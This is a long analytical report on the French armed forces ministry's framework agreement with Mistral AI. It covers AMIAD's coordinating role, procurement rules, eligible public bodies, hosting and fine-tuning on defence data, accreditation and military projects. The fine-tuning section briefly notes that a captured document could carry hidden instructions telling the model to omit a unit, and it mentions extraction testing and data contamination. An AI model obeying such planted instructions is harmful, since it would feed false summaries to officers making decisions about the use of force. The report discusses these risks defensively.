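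If AMIAD worked the same way, the naval staff in the example would provide the money and AMIAD would order the summariser. The navy would not need its own contract specialists for this purchase, and AMIAD would know about every order because it placed them. The staff would depend on AMIAD to act quickly and to check the delivery properly.

Each institution in the university trial has more to do. Amue, an agency that provides shared services to French universities, presented the trial in February in *MISTRAL ESR* (2026). It sent each interested institution a quote. The institution's access opened as soon as its order form arrived, and the invoice was to follow by the end of April. Each institution also appointed a contact person to help collect its users' experiences.

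Amue divided the computing capacity into 540 shares. Each share allowed 150,000 tokens a day, or 45 million over the 300 days of the trial. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. By early February, 72 institutions had reserved 515 shares, about 95% of the total. Half of the institutions had asked for five shares or fewer. The chat assistant was not due until the end of March, so at that stage institutions could only connect their own software to the model.

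The trial is also meant to prepare a framework agreement for higher education, which would set common terms while letting each institution decide what to buy. Amue plans to hold a Europe-wide call for tenders, after which each interested institution could sign its own contract under the agreement. Amue had not yet decided whether to choose one supplier or several.

Both arrangements are plausible templates for AMIAD and show that Mistral can supply a group of public users through either kind of ordering, but they do not show which kind the armed forces ministry chose. Both are limited trials, and neither document deals with classified information or mentions the defence agreement. The universities are also legally separate public bodies that sign contracts in their own name, whereas the navy is part of the state.

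### When the DGA is the buyer: the Airbus contract

A service that wants AI inside an existing military system may need a different contract. For example, the DGA is the buyer in Airbus's framework contract of December 2025, worth up to €50 million, and AMIAD collaborates on the work. The contract covers information systems that Airbus Defence and Space and Airbus Helicopters have supplied to the French forces, according to the press release *Airbus French Armed Forces AI Integration* (Joint Forces, 2025).

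In the first project, Airbus is to add AI to the Spationav maritime surveillance system to automatically merge the system's data with satellite surveillance data. Later projects may cover intelligence, cybersecurity and help with managing military telecommunications networks in real time.

The ministry might need both kinds of contract. The naval staff can use a summariser as a separate program and replace it without changing anything else. But to change Spationav, the DGA needs the company that built it and has to make sure the surveillance system keeps working. AMIAD can give expert advice and provide AI components for this kind of project, but the service's request has to go through the DGA's contract with the manufacturer.

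Mistral's models could also reach the forces through Airbus. Airbus signed its own agreement with Mistral for aeronautics in May 2026 and extended the cooperation to cybersecurity in November, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). If Airbus built a Mistral model into a system for the French forces, the DGA could pay Airbus for it without placing an order under the ministry's agreement with Mistral. AMIAD's list of orders would then not include every use of Mistral's models in the armed forces. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

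### The benefits and costs of central steering

The main argument for sending requests through AMIAD is that many services have similar needs. The agency can negotiate terms once, assess a model once and tell a service when another has already solved its problem. Earlier projects overlapped, which helped motivate AMIAD's creation and suggests that the services did not coordinate well on their own. The ministry chatbot is a more encouraging example. In the Assemblée nationale's published record of the January 2025 hearing, Rondepierre said that all the directorates had worked towards the same goal to deliver it.

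Central coordination also helps with data. Rondepierre told the deputies that the ministry kept intelligence, tactical and logistics data in separate silos with different classifications, although AI products would need to combine them. He said his main challenge for 2025 was finding technical ways to do this. If a single staff bought a summariser without solving this problem, the tool could only process that staff's own documents.

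AMIAD risks becoming a bottleneck. At the start of 2025, the ministry had nearly four uses of AI for each member of the agency's staff at Bruz. The services' own centres handle part of this work, and AMIAD has grown since. In March 2026, a ministry text in AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026) still listed 400 uses, and a target of 300 recruits by the end of the year. Even at that size, the agency would have little time for each project if every service needed its engineers for every order.

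AMIAD's distance from users is a further risk. An engineer at Bruz may not know which details a naval officer needs in a summary, and a model that works well on army reports may make mistakes with naval ones. Rondepierre told deputies that AMIAD tried to bring designers closer to users, as technology companies do, and that some of its experts had gone to sea on the frigate *Forbin*. The navy has also kept its own expertise. Its AI strategy, Cols bleus' *Stratégie d'intelligence artificielle pour la guerre navale* (2025), refers to both the navy's data and AI centre and AMIAD, and the navy expects sailors to acquire the skills themselves.

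A sensible compromise would be for AMIAD to set the terms, assess the models and keep the running total, while the services place routine orders and contact the agency about difficult ones. This would fit Rondepierre's promise to equip the forces without reducing their autonomy. It would speed up purchases if AMIAD's paperwork caused the delays, but limited computing capacity may be the cause instead. In the university trial, institutions placed their own orders and access opened at once, yet Amue still had to ration capacity. The ministry has not published how long its services wait for Mistral's products, or why.

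## How do the CEA, ONERA and the naval hydrographic service fit in?

The ministry announced that three public bodies, the CEA, ONERA and SHOM, may use the Mistral agreement. All three do defence work, but each has its own legal personality, budget and management, so it can sign or refuse contracts in its own name. The agreement gives them another way to buy Mistral's products, and AMIAD has less influence over them than over the ministry's own services.

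| Body | Legal form | Supervising ministers | Examples of defence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA, the atomic energy and alternative energies commission | Industrial and commercial public establishment | Energy, research, industry and armed forces | Nuclear warheads, reactors for warships |
| ONERA, the aerospace research office | Industrial and commercial public establishment | Armed forces | Aircraft and missile research, radar |
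| SHOM, the naval hydrographic and oceanographic service | Administrative public establishment | Armed forces | Seabed surveys, charts and ocean data for the navy |

An industrial and commercial establishment is a public body whose activities resemble those of a company, while an administrative establishment works under rules closer to a ministry's. Although SHOM's name refers to the navy, it has been a separate establishment since 2007.

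The CEA does the widest range of work of the three. The cover of its spring 2026 magazine featured batteries, display screens and thirty years of Simulation, the programme that replaced French nuclear tests with calculations and laboratory experiments.

### Why the agreement has to cover them expressly

Under article 1199 of the French Civil Code, a contract binds only its parties, and outsiders cannot enforce it. If the ministry had signed for the state alone, Mistral would have had no obligations to the CEA under the agreement, but the navy would still have been covered because it is part of the state.

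Another reason is that procurement law allows only identified buyers to place orders under a defence framework agreement. The rule exists because companies competing for an agreement need to know whom they may have to serve, and because the winner's rivals lose out if it can keep adding public customers without competition.

The EU Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2018, in a case about an Italian health authority that wanted to join another authority's cleaning and waste contract without a new tender. The court accepted that one authority can sign for others, as long as the documents clearly identify them and limit the total quantity.

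The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets ordinary contracts identify their buyers either by name or as a clearly defined category. The ministry may have covered the establishments it supervises as a group, which would fit an announcement that gave three of them as examples.

According to the preamble to the same directive, EU law does not oblige an authority to buy under a framework agreement that covers it. French law also lets buyers conclude a framework agreement with a maximum and no minimum. An authority covered by a framework agreement is therefore usually entitled, but not required, to order under it.

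A framework agreement can still include firm commitments. One for soldiers' communication equipment, described in the TED notice *Fourniture d’un système de communication pour le combattant débarqué et prestations associées*, has a fixed part as well as a part for purchase orders. If the ministry promised Mistral a minimum, the three bodies would owe a share of it only if they had agreed to that.

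Payment may also work differently for a separate body. When the Ministère de l'économie gave DINUM money for Mistral's models, it relied on a 2004 decree about delegation between state services. SHOM is not a state service in that sense, so it would probably have to place its own order or find another legal basis for paying AMIAD.

Legally separate bodies can buy from Mistral together on a large scale. *CDC Partners with Mistral AI* (Torregano, 2026) reported that 19 subsidiaries of Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial group, had joined a purchasing initiative with 40,000 licences at launch and up to 100,000 later.

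### The CEA already used Mistral's models

The CEA had worked with Mistral for more than two years when it renewed their agreement on 22 June 2026, so their cooperation began at least 18 months before the ministry notified Mistral of the framework agreement. The cooperation centres on Maïa, an experimental generative AI platform for the CEA's 22,000 staff.

An undated CEA job advert on the website Jobijoba describes a national platform, probably Maïa, built on language models such as Mistral Large, with vLLM to run them efficiently and Open WebUI as the chat interface. The CEA wanted an apprentice to help build tools that add passages from its own documents to a user's question for the model to use in its answer. The CEA thus has engineers who can build around Mistral's models and may need less help from AMIAD than a naval staff would.

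In a draft charter of March 2026, the CEA (2026) set out which information its staff may give to which tool:

- Maïa handles unclassified information, with extra conditions for confidential material.
- Scott.ia, on the classified networks of the CEA's military applications division, is the only tool for classified information.
- Internet services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's own Le Chat may receive only public information.

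Staff may therefore give internal documents to a Mistral model on the CEA's own platform but not to Le Chat. The charter recommends French or European products, but having a French supplier does not make an internet service acceptable for internal data.

The charter does not name the model behind Scott.ia. It could plausibly be one of Mistral's, since the CEA already runs them elsewhere, but this does not establish that the nuclear weapons division uses them.

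Maïa does not prove that the CEA has used the ministry's agreement. The CEA presented the June 2026 deal as a renewal of its own agreement with Mistral, which suggests a separate contract. It could still have used the ministry's terms to continue an existing project, but no public source establishes that it did.

The CEA also develops AI itself, mainly at CEA-List, its institute for digital systems. CEA-List's *Rapport d’activité scientifique 2025* (2026) covers programmes launched in January 2026 on AI agents, adapting language models to specialised fields, and world models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change.

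The CEA has large computing resources too. Its TGCC computing centre will host Alice Recoque, a European supercomputer designed to perform at least a billion billion operations per second, according to Eviden's *Liste de citations contrat Alice Recoque* (2025). The CEA (2026) is preparing a supercomputer for health data, due by the end of 2027. Both machines are for civilian use, and neither is evidence that computing has been set aside for Mistral's models.

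### What ONERA and SHOM could do with them

ONERA and SHOM have worked on AI for data that a chat assistant is poorly suited to analyse. ONERA researchers helped create a public collection of satellite image pairs, released in 2018, for training neural networks to detect changes in cities. In 2020, SHOM's Julian Le Deunf and colleagues published a review of automatic methods for finding errors in sonar depth measurements.

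Army Recognition suggested that ONERA could use Mistral's products for aeronautical and defence research, and SHOM for hydrographic and other geographical data. These suggestions reflect the two bodies' general work, not reported projects. When Assemblée nationale deputies questioned Rondepierre in January 2025, he said that few of Mistral's other customers worked on satellite or hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light and can help identify materials. He did not mention ONERA in that answer, although it has expertise in this field.

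Simpler uses would need less new research. ONERA engineers could use an AI assistant to write code or search old technical reports. SHOM could use one to draft translations of foreign navigation warnings, although a specialist would have to check every position and depth before a ship relied on the translations.

It is not publicly known whether ONERA and SHOM would run Mistral's products on their own computers or the ministry's. ONERA has supercomputers for simulating airflow, but these may lack the graphics processors that large language models need.

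There is no public report of an order by ONERA or SHOM. Marchandon and Army Recognition named them only as eligible users. Mistral AI's April 2026 page about its work with the ministry mentions AMIAD but neither of them. The summary of Thierry's October 2026 interview lists several uses of the partnership but attributes none to ONERA, SHOM or the CEA. ONERA or SHOM may still have placed a small software order, since one would not normally make the news.

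### AMIAD's research with the CEA

AMIAD's research ties with the CEA are older than the Mistral agreement and separate from it. An instruction published in the Bulletin officiel des armées in September 2024 provides for joint teams, hosted by AMIAD, with public research organisations such as the CEA, the CNRS and Inria. AMIAD can also support outside laboratories with operational data, computing time and money. The instruction does not mention ONERA or the naval hydrographic service (SHOM), but it lists the three partners as examples, so AMIAD could form teams with others.

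Rondepierre told deputies that AMIAD was working with existing research organisations, including the CEA, and had hired doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. He did not say how many worked with the CEA.

AMIAD's agreement with ENSTA, a French engineering school, shows more clearly how such a partnership can work. The two signed it on 18 February 2026 to create a joint laboratory for AI in robots and drones, where their research teams share technology and resources, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d’un laboratoire dédié à l’IA et de la robotique*.

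The CEA contributes researchers and knowledge to mixed teams, but it would be a customer under the Mistral agreement. A CEA researcher could join a team at Palaiseau whether or not the CEA orders anything from Mistral, and a CEA accounts office could order a chat assistant without doing any research with AMIAD.

The CEA also has expertise that could help AMIAD judge AI systems. Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) reports that the ministry honoured two CEA-List tools, PyRAT and PARTICUL, in a competition. AMIAD experts attended the ceremony. PyRAT checks mathematically whether a neural network's outputs stay within set limits when its inputs vary. Such methods work best on networks much smaller than a large language model, so the prize does not mean the CEA can verify Mistral's products this way.

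### The limits of AMIAD's authority

AMIAD's instruction gives it a coordinating role towards the ministry's armed forces, directorates and services, but not towards public establishments. The director's position as technical authority does not let him order ONERA to adopt a Mistral model or stop SHOM from choosing another supplier.

The minister has more influence, but under French administrative law a supervising minister has only the powers over an establishment that legal texts grant. The armed forces ministry could work through the budgets, objectives or governing boards of ONERA and SHOM to encourage them to use the agreement. With the CEA, it would have to take account of three other ministers. The state also sets goals for the CEA in multi-year contracts, and the most recent one to be evaluated covered 2021 to 2025, according to Vie publique.

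The Mistral agreement is AMIAD's strongest means of influence because, depending on its terms, the agency may be able to set conditions for orders or require users to share their experience. AMIAD would lose that influence over any body that bought through another contract, as the CEA can easily do. Even the CEA's nuclear weapons division runs its own tenders. In January 2026 the division sought a contractor for alarm and antenna systems in a storage building, in its own name and under the ordinary procurement rules (TED, *Marché CFIS du bâtiment d’entreposage à sec*, 2026).

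The CEA also makes its own agreements with defence companies. CEA-List's *Thales and CEA partner on trusted generative AI for defence and security* announced a renewable three-year partnership to bring generative AI into Thales's products. AMIAD could learn from this work and from the CEA's long experience of running Mistral's models, but AMIAD's instruction does not oblige the CEA to share either.

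This independence lets the CEA adapt Maïa to its scientists' needs without waiting for AMIAD, but the two organisations may pay for similar tools or solve the same security problem twice.

### Nuclear weapons and civilian research under one agreement

The ministry's announcement named the whole CEA, not just its military applications division. If the contract is equally broad, a CEA battery researcher could order Mistral's tools on terms the armed forces ministry negotiated. The CEA would then have to decide whether a civilian research budget should pay for the order, and whether its industrial partners' data could go into the tools.

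If the contract covers only defence work, the CEA would have to decide which projects qualify, and it could not do so just by looking at which division runs them. The missile manufacturer MBDA has worked with the CEA since 2016 and draws on the CEA's technological research division for electronics, cybersecurity and AI (CEA, 2026). That division also works for civilian industry, so a single team may have both military and civilian uses for the same model.

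Rondepierre told deputies that nuclear deterrence was the ultimate example of a use that must remain in the hands of the state, and that France needed its own AI expertise for it. He also said that AMIAD audits outside tools for security and for alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. An audit for the navy would not by itself allow a Mistral model onto the networks of the CEA's military applications division, which have their own secrecy rules. The CEA's warhead designers may therefore have to wait longer for Mistral's newest models than its battery researchers, even though the armed forces ministry negotiated the agreement.

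## Where do the models run, and who checks them?

In the January 2026 statement that Marchandon quoted, Mistral said its products would run "on France's own infrastructure". Neither the company nor the ministry has publicly identified which computers it meant. The phrase could describe several arrangements, which differ in who can read an officer's questions and who can copy a model trained on defence data.

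### What "France's own infrastructure" can mean

A language model is mostly a large file of weights. To run it, an administrator copies the file onto a server and loads it into the memory of graphics processors. Users send their questions, called prompts, to that server. None of this requires sending data to the company that made the model.

A model with 24 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 48 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. This makes it easy for the ministry to install the model on a network with no outside connection, but also for a dishonest administrator to copy it.

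Control depends mainly on who administers the server, because ordinary software can process a prompt only in readable form, and many systems also log questions and answers.

| Where the model runs | Who could read prompts and documents | Who could copy the fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry servers on its internal network | The ministry's administrators | The ministry's administrators |
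| Private cloud at a hosting company | The ministry's administrators and possibly the host's | The ministry's administrators and possibly the host's |
| Isolated classified network | Administrators with clearance for that network | Administrators with clearance for that network |
| Mistral's own online service, for comparison | Mistral, within the limits of its contract | Mistral |

In the first three cases, Mistral's engineers could see more if the ministry gave them access to fix faults or fine-tune a model. Some software also sends usage data back to its maker unless an administrator turns this off.

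A private cloud is a set of servers reserved for one customer, on its own premises or at a hosting company. Army Recognition included private clouds in its account of the deal. TechRepublic read Mistral's statement as ruling out foreign and commercial clouds, though the published text does not mention clouds. Both accounts could be right if the private cloud belongs to the ministry.

The civil administration accepted an outside host for its own trial. Under the agreement between DINUM and the Ministère de l'économie, Mistral's proprietary models run on dedicated servers at Outscale, a French cloud company, with the SecNumCloud security qualification. Many people would also call this French infrastructure, although the state doesn't run the servers.

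An isolated network gives the strongest protection against remote theft, but it also means Mistral cannot log in from Paris to repair a fault. Either a cleared engineer has to visit, or the ministry's own staff have to know the software well enough to repair the fault themselves.

### The ministry's computers and AI platforms

The ministry's most powerful AI computer is ASGARD, a French acronym for "sovereign architecture for generating artificial intelligence for research and defence". The Ministère des Armées (2024) announced on 24 October 2024 that the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange would supply it. It is at Mont-Valérien in Suresnes, just outside Paris. The machine was to have no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. The ministry planned to open it to defence companies as well as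 the armed forces.

The ministry inaugurated ASGARD in September 2025, according to its text in AASSDN, and planned to have it fully working by the end of that year, around the time it notified Mistral of the framework agreement. OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), an AI-generated summary, names the ministry and AMIAD as ASGARD's operators.

ASGARD's designers also divided the machine internally. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes physical compartments, strict identity checks, segmented computing nodes and activity logs for audits. Such divisions can stop people on one project from reading another's data. The article also lists radar signals, video and underwater sound among the data the storage system can handle, so language models have to share the machine with very different work.

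Most ministry staff are more likely to use GenIAl.intradef, an assistant on the ministry's internal network, Intradef. The Ministère des Armées (2025) listed its first functions as answering questions, summarising, translating, transcribing speech and extracting text from images. AMIAD delivered the assistant, but the data and AI centre of the general secretariat for administration had worked on the platform since 2022, according to the Ministère des Armées' *GenIAl.intradef* (2025). AMIAD produced the platform's first model adapted to ministry vocabulary.

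GenIAl depends on C1DR, a cloud on Intradef, and Artemis.IA, a secure base on which the ministry can install AI services. At the Assemblée nationale's January 2025 hearing, the deputy Édouard Bénard complained that the Artemis.IA programme, which Thales and Atos were carrying out, had shown no concrete results. Rondepierre replied that he had conceived it himself in 2015, probably too early for the technology.

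| System | Network | Main purpose | Publicly known to run a Mistral model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Isolated and classified | Training and running models on sensitive data | No |
| GenIAl.intradef | Intradef | Everyday assistant for ministry staff | No, the base model is undisclosed |
| C1DR | Intradef | Cloud hosting | No |
| Artemis.IA | Supports GenIAl on Intradef | Secure base for AI services | No |
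| Maïa | The CEA's own platform | Assistant for CEA staff | Yes, under the CEA's separate agreement |

GenIAl began to reach staff in December 2024, a year before the framework agreement, so the ministry must have obtained any Mistral weights it used then some other way. A Mistral model would be a plausible choice for GenIAl, since the ministry wanted a sovereign tool and could download one of Mistral's models for free.

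ASGARD is the natural place to fine-tune a model on classified documents, and Intradef to offer office staff an assistant. The ministry may well use both for Mistral's products, but it has not confirmed this. The CEA's Maïa is the only confirmed host in the table.

### Fine-tuning on defence data, step by step

ASGARD had not yet arrived when Rondepierre told deputies that retraining a large language model for defence would take up the ministry's whole existing computer. Fine-tuning needs much less computing because it uses far fewer examples.

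The ministry has not published its method. An imaginary example, such as a naval staff that wants a model to summarise its reports, makes the usual steps easier to follow.

The navy first collects old reports together with good summaries that officers wrote. It removes duplicates and obsolete instructions, then decides which documents the model may learn from. This decision matters because a fact the model has learned can appear in its answers to any user, regardless of their clearance.

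The safe course is to treat a fine-tuned model as at least as sensitive as the most sensitive document in its training data. Rondepierre told deputies that the ministry still handles secrets as if they were paper documents locked in safes. A model trained on both intelligence and logistics files combines material that the ministry would otherwise store separately.

Training a model on bad data can do as much damage as training it on secret data. The defence ethics committee, which advises the minister, warned in its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* that deliberate or accidental contamination of data can distort what a model learns. If many of the old summaries left out the same kind of detail, the new model would probably leave it out too.

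During training, the software shows the model part of a text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and slightly adjusts the weights to make the real one more likely. After many repetitions, the model learns naval abbreviations and the layout of a good summary. It may also memorise a name or a position that appears often in the data and later repeat it word for word. Training for too long on a narrow set of documents can weaken its general abilities.

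Mistral said it would do the fine-tuning itself. To work with classified data, its engineers would need clearance and access to a secure site. Alternatively, Mistral could give AMIAD the tools and let the agency's staff run them. This would keep the data away from the company, but AMIAD would need staff who can diagnose a failed training run.

The testers try the fine-tuned model on reports that they kept out of the training data, since a model can do well on familiar documents by remembering them. They compare it with the original model to check that the training helped. They should also try to make it reveal its training documents.

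*Mistral-Military-24B*, a public example that an outside developer, not AMIAD, fine-tuned from Mistral Small 3.1, gives an idea of the possible gain. It scored 57.6% on a test of military knowledge, against 50.9% for the original. When asked to name the small quadcopter that French infantry use for close reconnaissance, the original model answered Patroller, a large long-endurance drone, while the fine-tuned version correctly answered NX70.

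Fine-tuning adds 67 correct answers per 1,000 questions, but the model would still get 424 wrong. A quiz score is also weak evidence of how well the model summarises reports. Naval officers would have to check each test summary against the original report for invented facts, missing warnings and changed numbers.

To install a model, administrators copy the approved weights to the right network and confirm that nobody has altered the file. They decide who may use the model and how long to keep logs, which can contain secrets. The documents that users give the model are another risk. A captured file might contain hidden instructions to leave out a particular unit, and the model may follow them.

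The naval model has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies new documents. If Mistral releases a better base model, engineers usually have to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests, because the old adjustments do not fit the new weights. On an isolated network, someone also has to carry in every update, so users may keep working with an old version long after people elsewhere have switched to a newer one.

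Removing information from a model is harder than adding it. If the navy finds that it included a document in the training data by mistake, it cannot delete the file from the model. The reliable remedy is to return to an earlier version and train it again without the document.

The navy can avoid some of these problems by keeping its facts in a searchable database and giving the model only the passages that the user is allowed to read. Staff can correct or delete a database entry in minutes. Fine-tuning would then mainly teach the model vocabulary and style, which may not require the most sensitive documents.

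### What AMIAD has to check

AMIAD's 2024 instruction, published in the Bulletin officiel des armées, provides for several kinds of check:

- The quality, certification and data cell assesses whether the agency's own products conform to requirements.
- The same cell sets the method for AMIAD's technical evaluations of outside products.
- AI engineers examine systems that other organisations have developed.
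- Security experts protect AMIAD's own products and study threats specific to AI.
- The technical departments together may label defence AI products and, where appropriate, certify them.

A Mistral model could fall under both of the first two. It comes from an outside company, but once AMIAD has adapted it and delivered it to the navy, it is also the agency's own product. Evaluating it twice would be sensible, because fine-tuning can change how it behaves.

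The instruction does not include the criteria for a label or a certificate, and it does not require a service to wait for either before using a product. AMIAD has not published an evaluation of a Mistral model. Rondepierre told deputies that the agency audits outside tools to find out exactly what they contain. An audit can only partly do this for a language model, because engineers can inspect the software and test the answers but cannot predict every response by reading billions of weights.

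As technical authority, the director can also issue a formal opinion based on an evaluation. The opinion is influential, but connecting a system to a network requires separate permission.

### Who grants security accreditation

Security accreditation is the formal decision that an information system may handle data of a given sensitivity. In normal French government practice, a senior official designated as the accreditation authority makes this decision after studying a file on the system's risks and protections. The supplier cannot accredit its own product. By signing the accreditation, the official accepts the remaining risks on behalf of the organisation, usually for a limited time.

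The accreditation decision covers the whole system, including the servers, network, user accounts and maintenance arrangements. A Mistral model could therefore be accredited on Intradef but not on a submarine's network. A major change, such as a new version or a connection to another database, may require a fresh decision.

The ministry has not named the accreditation authority for any system that runs Mistral's models. AMIAD handles accreditation matters for the whole ministry, but Rondepierre did not tell deputies that he signs the decisions. Under the instruction, AMIAD's security experts are to carry out the security procedures for its products and help adapt the ministry's own to AI, but the director is not made an accreditation authority. AMIAD may prepare the file while an official outside the agency makes the decision.

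Accreditation is mainly about protecting information, so an accredited summariser can still produce bad summaries. Army Recognition was right to list accreditation, model evaluation and human validation as separate requirements for Mistral's tools.

### One agency to promote and evaluate AI

According to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, AMIAD's main mission is to spread AI through the armed forces. The agency also has to judge whether particular AI products are good enough.

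There are good reasons for one agency to both build and test models. Few people understand language models, hold a security clearance and are willing to work for the state, so the ministry would struggle to staff two agencies. Engineers who build models also know where they tend to fail. AMIAD can test a product on real defence data that an outside laboratory may not be allowed to see, and it can fix a fault as soon as it finds one.

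An agency under pressure to deliver may be too lenient in its checks. AMIAD's organisation adds to this risk because the quality, certification and data cell reports to the head of project management, who is also responsible for meeting deadlines. If the naval summariser were three months late and failed a test, the same manager would have to deal with both problems. Rondepierre also told deputies that the agency had to move fast and accept the risk of making mistakes, and that he took responsibility for that.

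Other organisations can catch some of the errors. The navy can refuse a poor product, an accreditation authority outside AMIAD can reject an insecure one, and the DGA has its own responsibilities for weapons. But each may lack the expertise to challenge AMIAD on how a language model behaves.

The ethics committee recommended that the ministry match the depth of an evaluation to the benefits and risks of the system. The ministry could decide how independent the evaluators should be in the same way. AMIAD can reasonably approve its own tool for translating routine letters. For a tool that helps a commander choose targets, the ministry would be wiser to use evaluators who do not report to the project's managers. It could start by moving the quality cell out of project management and having it report directly to the director.

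### Rules on human control of force

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how the system is used, so a civilian CEA researcher using the same Mistral model as the navy would not automatically be exempt. The ethics committee noted that the armed forces' use of AI in operations remains subject to international humanitarian law, the French constitution and French legislation.

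The minister appoints the committee's 18 members, who include retired and serving officers, academics, an ONERA research director and an adviser from the DGA. The committee can only make recommendations. Its opinion on AI contains nine principles and twelve recommendations for the forces in general and is not a review of Mistral's products.

The committee tied the degree of human decision in the use of force to the situation, which the commander has to judge. It did not call for a person to approve every action of a machine. During a mass missile attack, for example, automatic systems may have to react faster than people can. But people must decide whether to accept a risk, and a commander cannot shift responsibility to an AI system.

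Rondepierre described two ways to apply this to a drone. A commander can approve the strike or, before launch, set clear conditions for firing in case jamming cuts the radio link. He said AMIAD would fail in its mission if it didn't give commanders the technical means to exercise this responsibility. He also told deputies that the engineers who build such systems know their effects very precisely and can explain them. That claim is more convincing for a system with a few fixed functions than for a language model, which can answer almost any question in many different ways.

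Under article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, France must also check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare comply with international law. The committee thought that certain uses of AI can amount to a prohibited method or means of combat, although the technology is not in itself a weapon. It wanted legal checks from development through to operational use, particularly where AI identifies targets or helps to open fire. Rondepierre expected AI to change the kind of evidence these reviews require, but did not think it made them obsolete.

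An AI tool that summarises reports would probably not need a weapons review, yet it could still influence the use of force. If a report places civilians near a target and the summary leaves them out, the officer who approves the strike is fully in charge but decides on false information. The committee's recommendations on training are most useful in such cases. It wanted soldiers to learn to notice when an AI tool is failing and to keep the skills to work without one. It also wanted commanders to feel free to doubt the tool's results and to verify them when there is time.

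### Limits on use in the Mistral agreement

Neither the ministry nor Mistral has published any limits on what the forces may do with the company's models. The technology news site Trending Topics reported that Mistral would not comment on the models' use for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The company's April 2026 page about its work with AMIAD (Mistral AI) mentions neither subject. The contract may contain restrictions, or it may rely solely on French and international law.

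The question matters in practice because the cooperation has always extended beyond office work. According to the Ministère des Armées, the 2025 memorandum covered robotics and embedded models. Introducing Thierry's October 2026 interview, Numerama connected the partnership with Pendragon, a military robotics unit, and asked whether the French forces can use AI in operations and still guarantee respect for humanitarian law.

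Mistral would have difficulty enforcing any limits alone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for forbidden uses and close an account, but on ASGARD, Mistral would see prompts and answers only if the ministry shared them. Enforcing a restriction there would depend on the ministry's logs and discipline, or on Mistral having the right to send security-cleared auditors.

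## What has the agreement been used for so far?

By late 2026, public accounts had linked Mistral's models to four French military projects: a tool for drafting arms contracts, a tool for planning naval missions, a robotic combat unit called Pendragon and a command system called Arcadia. The ministry could plausibly have ordered the two tools under the Mistral agreement. Pendragon and Arcadia are larger, separate projects that involve many other organisations. No order under the agreement is public, and neither the ministry nor Mistral appears to have published any results.

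| Use | What the AI is for | Likely users | State in late 2026 | Most likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms contracts | Drafting text | DGA buyers and lawyers | Not public | The Mistral agreement |
| Naval missions | Helping to plan them | Naval staffs | Not public | The Mistral agreement, perhaps with joint development |
| Pendragon | Coordinating robots and drones | Army units that test it | Experimental, planned for 2027 | Separate project, perhaps with research under the 2025 memorandum |
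| Arcadia | Combining battlefield data to help commanders decide | Command posts | Trials in exercises, in service at the end of 2027 at the earliest | Separate programme |

The last column is inferred from what each project does, because officials and journalists usually speak of a "partnership" with Mistral without saying which agreement they mean.

### Drafting contracts and planning naval missions

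The most specific list of uses comes from Thierry's interview with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical sub-director, on 31 October 2026. In one summary, Numerama wrote that the partnership served to write arms contracts, plan naval missions and steer Pendragon. In another, it listed the Mistral partnership and Pendragon side by side, as if they were separate projects. The evidence that Mistral's models help with contracts and naval planning is therefore better than the evidence that they direct Pendragon's robots.

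The DGA's staff are the obvious users of a contract tool. Such a tool would typically take a description of the purchase, then find and adapt suitable standard clauses. Language models are fairly good at this because contracts repeat a lot of text. But a draft that reads well can still cite a repealed article or leave out a penalty for late delivery. A specialist reads the draft before anyone signs, so the DGA gains little if checking takes as long as writing used to.

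Naval planning is harder because a staff planning a frigate's patrol has to reconcile its orders with fuel, weather, port calls and the availability of other ships. A language model can read the orders and draft several options, but ordinary planning software calculates distances and fuel more reliably. A sensible design would have the model call that software and explain the results to an officer, who would choose among the options. It is not publicly known whether AMIAD built its tool this way.

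Both uses fit what the ministry announced in January 2026, which was access to Mistral's software and help from its engineers. Numerama's summaries don't make clear whether officials use either tool every day or are still testing it.

### Pendragon, a robotic combat unit

Pendragon is an attempt to build the French army's first robotic combat unit by 2027. About twenty machines, some on the ground and some in the air, are supposed to cooperate without a person steering each one. AMIAD runs the project with the army's Future Combat Command, according to the July 2026 Senate report by Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), *Rapport d'information*. AMIAD described five lines of work to the senators:

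- software that reasons about tactics, revises its plan in real time and directs the whole group
- the autonomy of each individual machine
- field trials with army regiments, the Saint-Cyr military academy and the army's technical section
- tactics and scenarios, which the Future Combat Command is writing
- connections to the army's existing command systems

The project also tests navigation without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. A drone might instead navigate by comparing its camera images with known landmarks.

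For Pendragon, the ministry set an operational goal and let companies and laboratories propose ways to reach it, whereas weapons programmes usually begin with a detailed specification. AMIAD puts the parts together, and the ministry keeps control of the overall design and the most critical functions.

The senators' account of Pendragon does not mention Mistral. A language model could help by turning a commander's order to watch a bridge into separate tasks for several machines. But AMIAD told the senators that computing power, energy and cooling limit the AI that a drone or vehicle can carry. A large model would probably have to run at a command post and communicate with the robots by radio, while a model small enough to run on the robots would be less capable. Robotics and embedded models were research themes of the 2025 memorandum, so any work by Mistral on Pendragon fits the memorandum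 better than the Mistral agreement.

The confusion may date back to the day of the memorandum, when a Ministère des Armées press release also reported that the minister had given AMIAD a project to develop autonomous robots that work in packs. The description fits Pendragon, but the release presented the robots and the Mistral memorandum as separate items.

Mistral is unlikely to object to such a use. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business" (AFP, *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used*, 2026), though he was speaking about defence customers in general, not about Pendragon.

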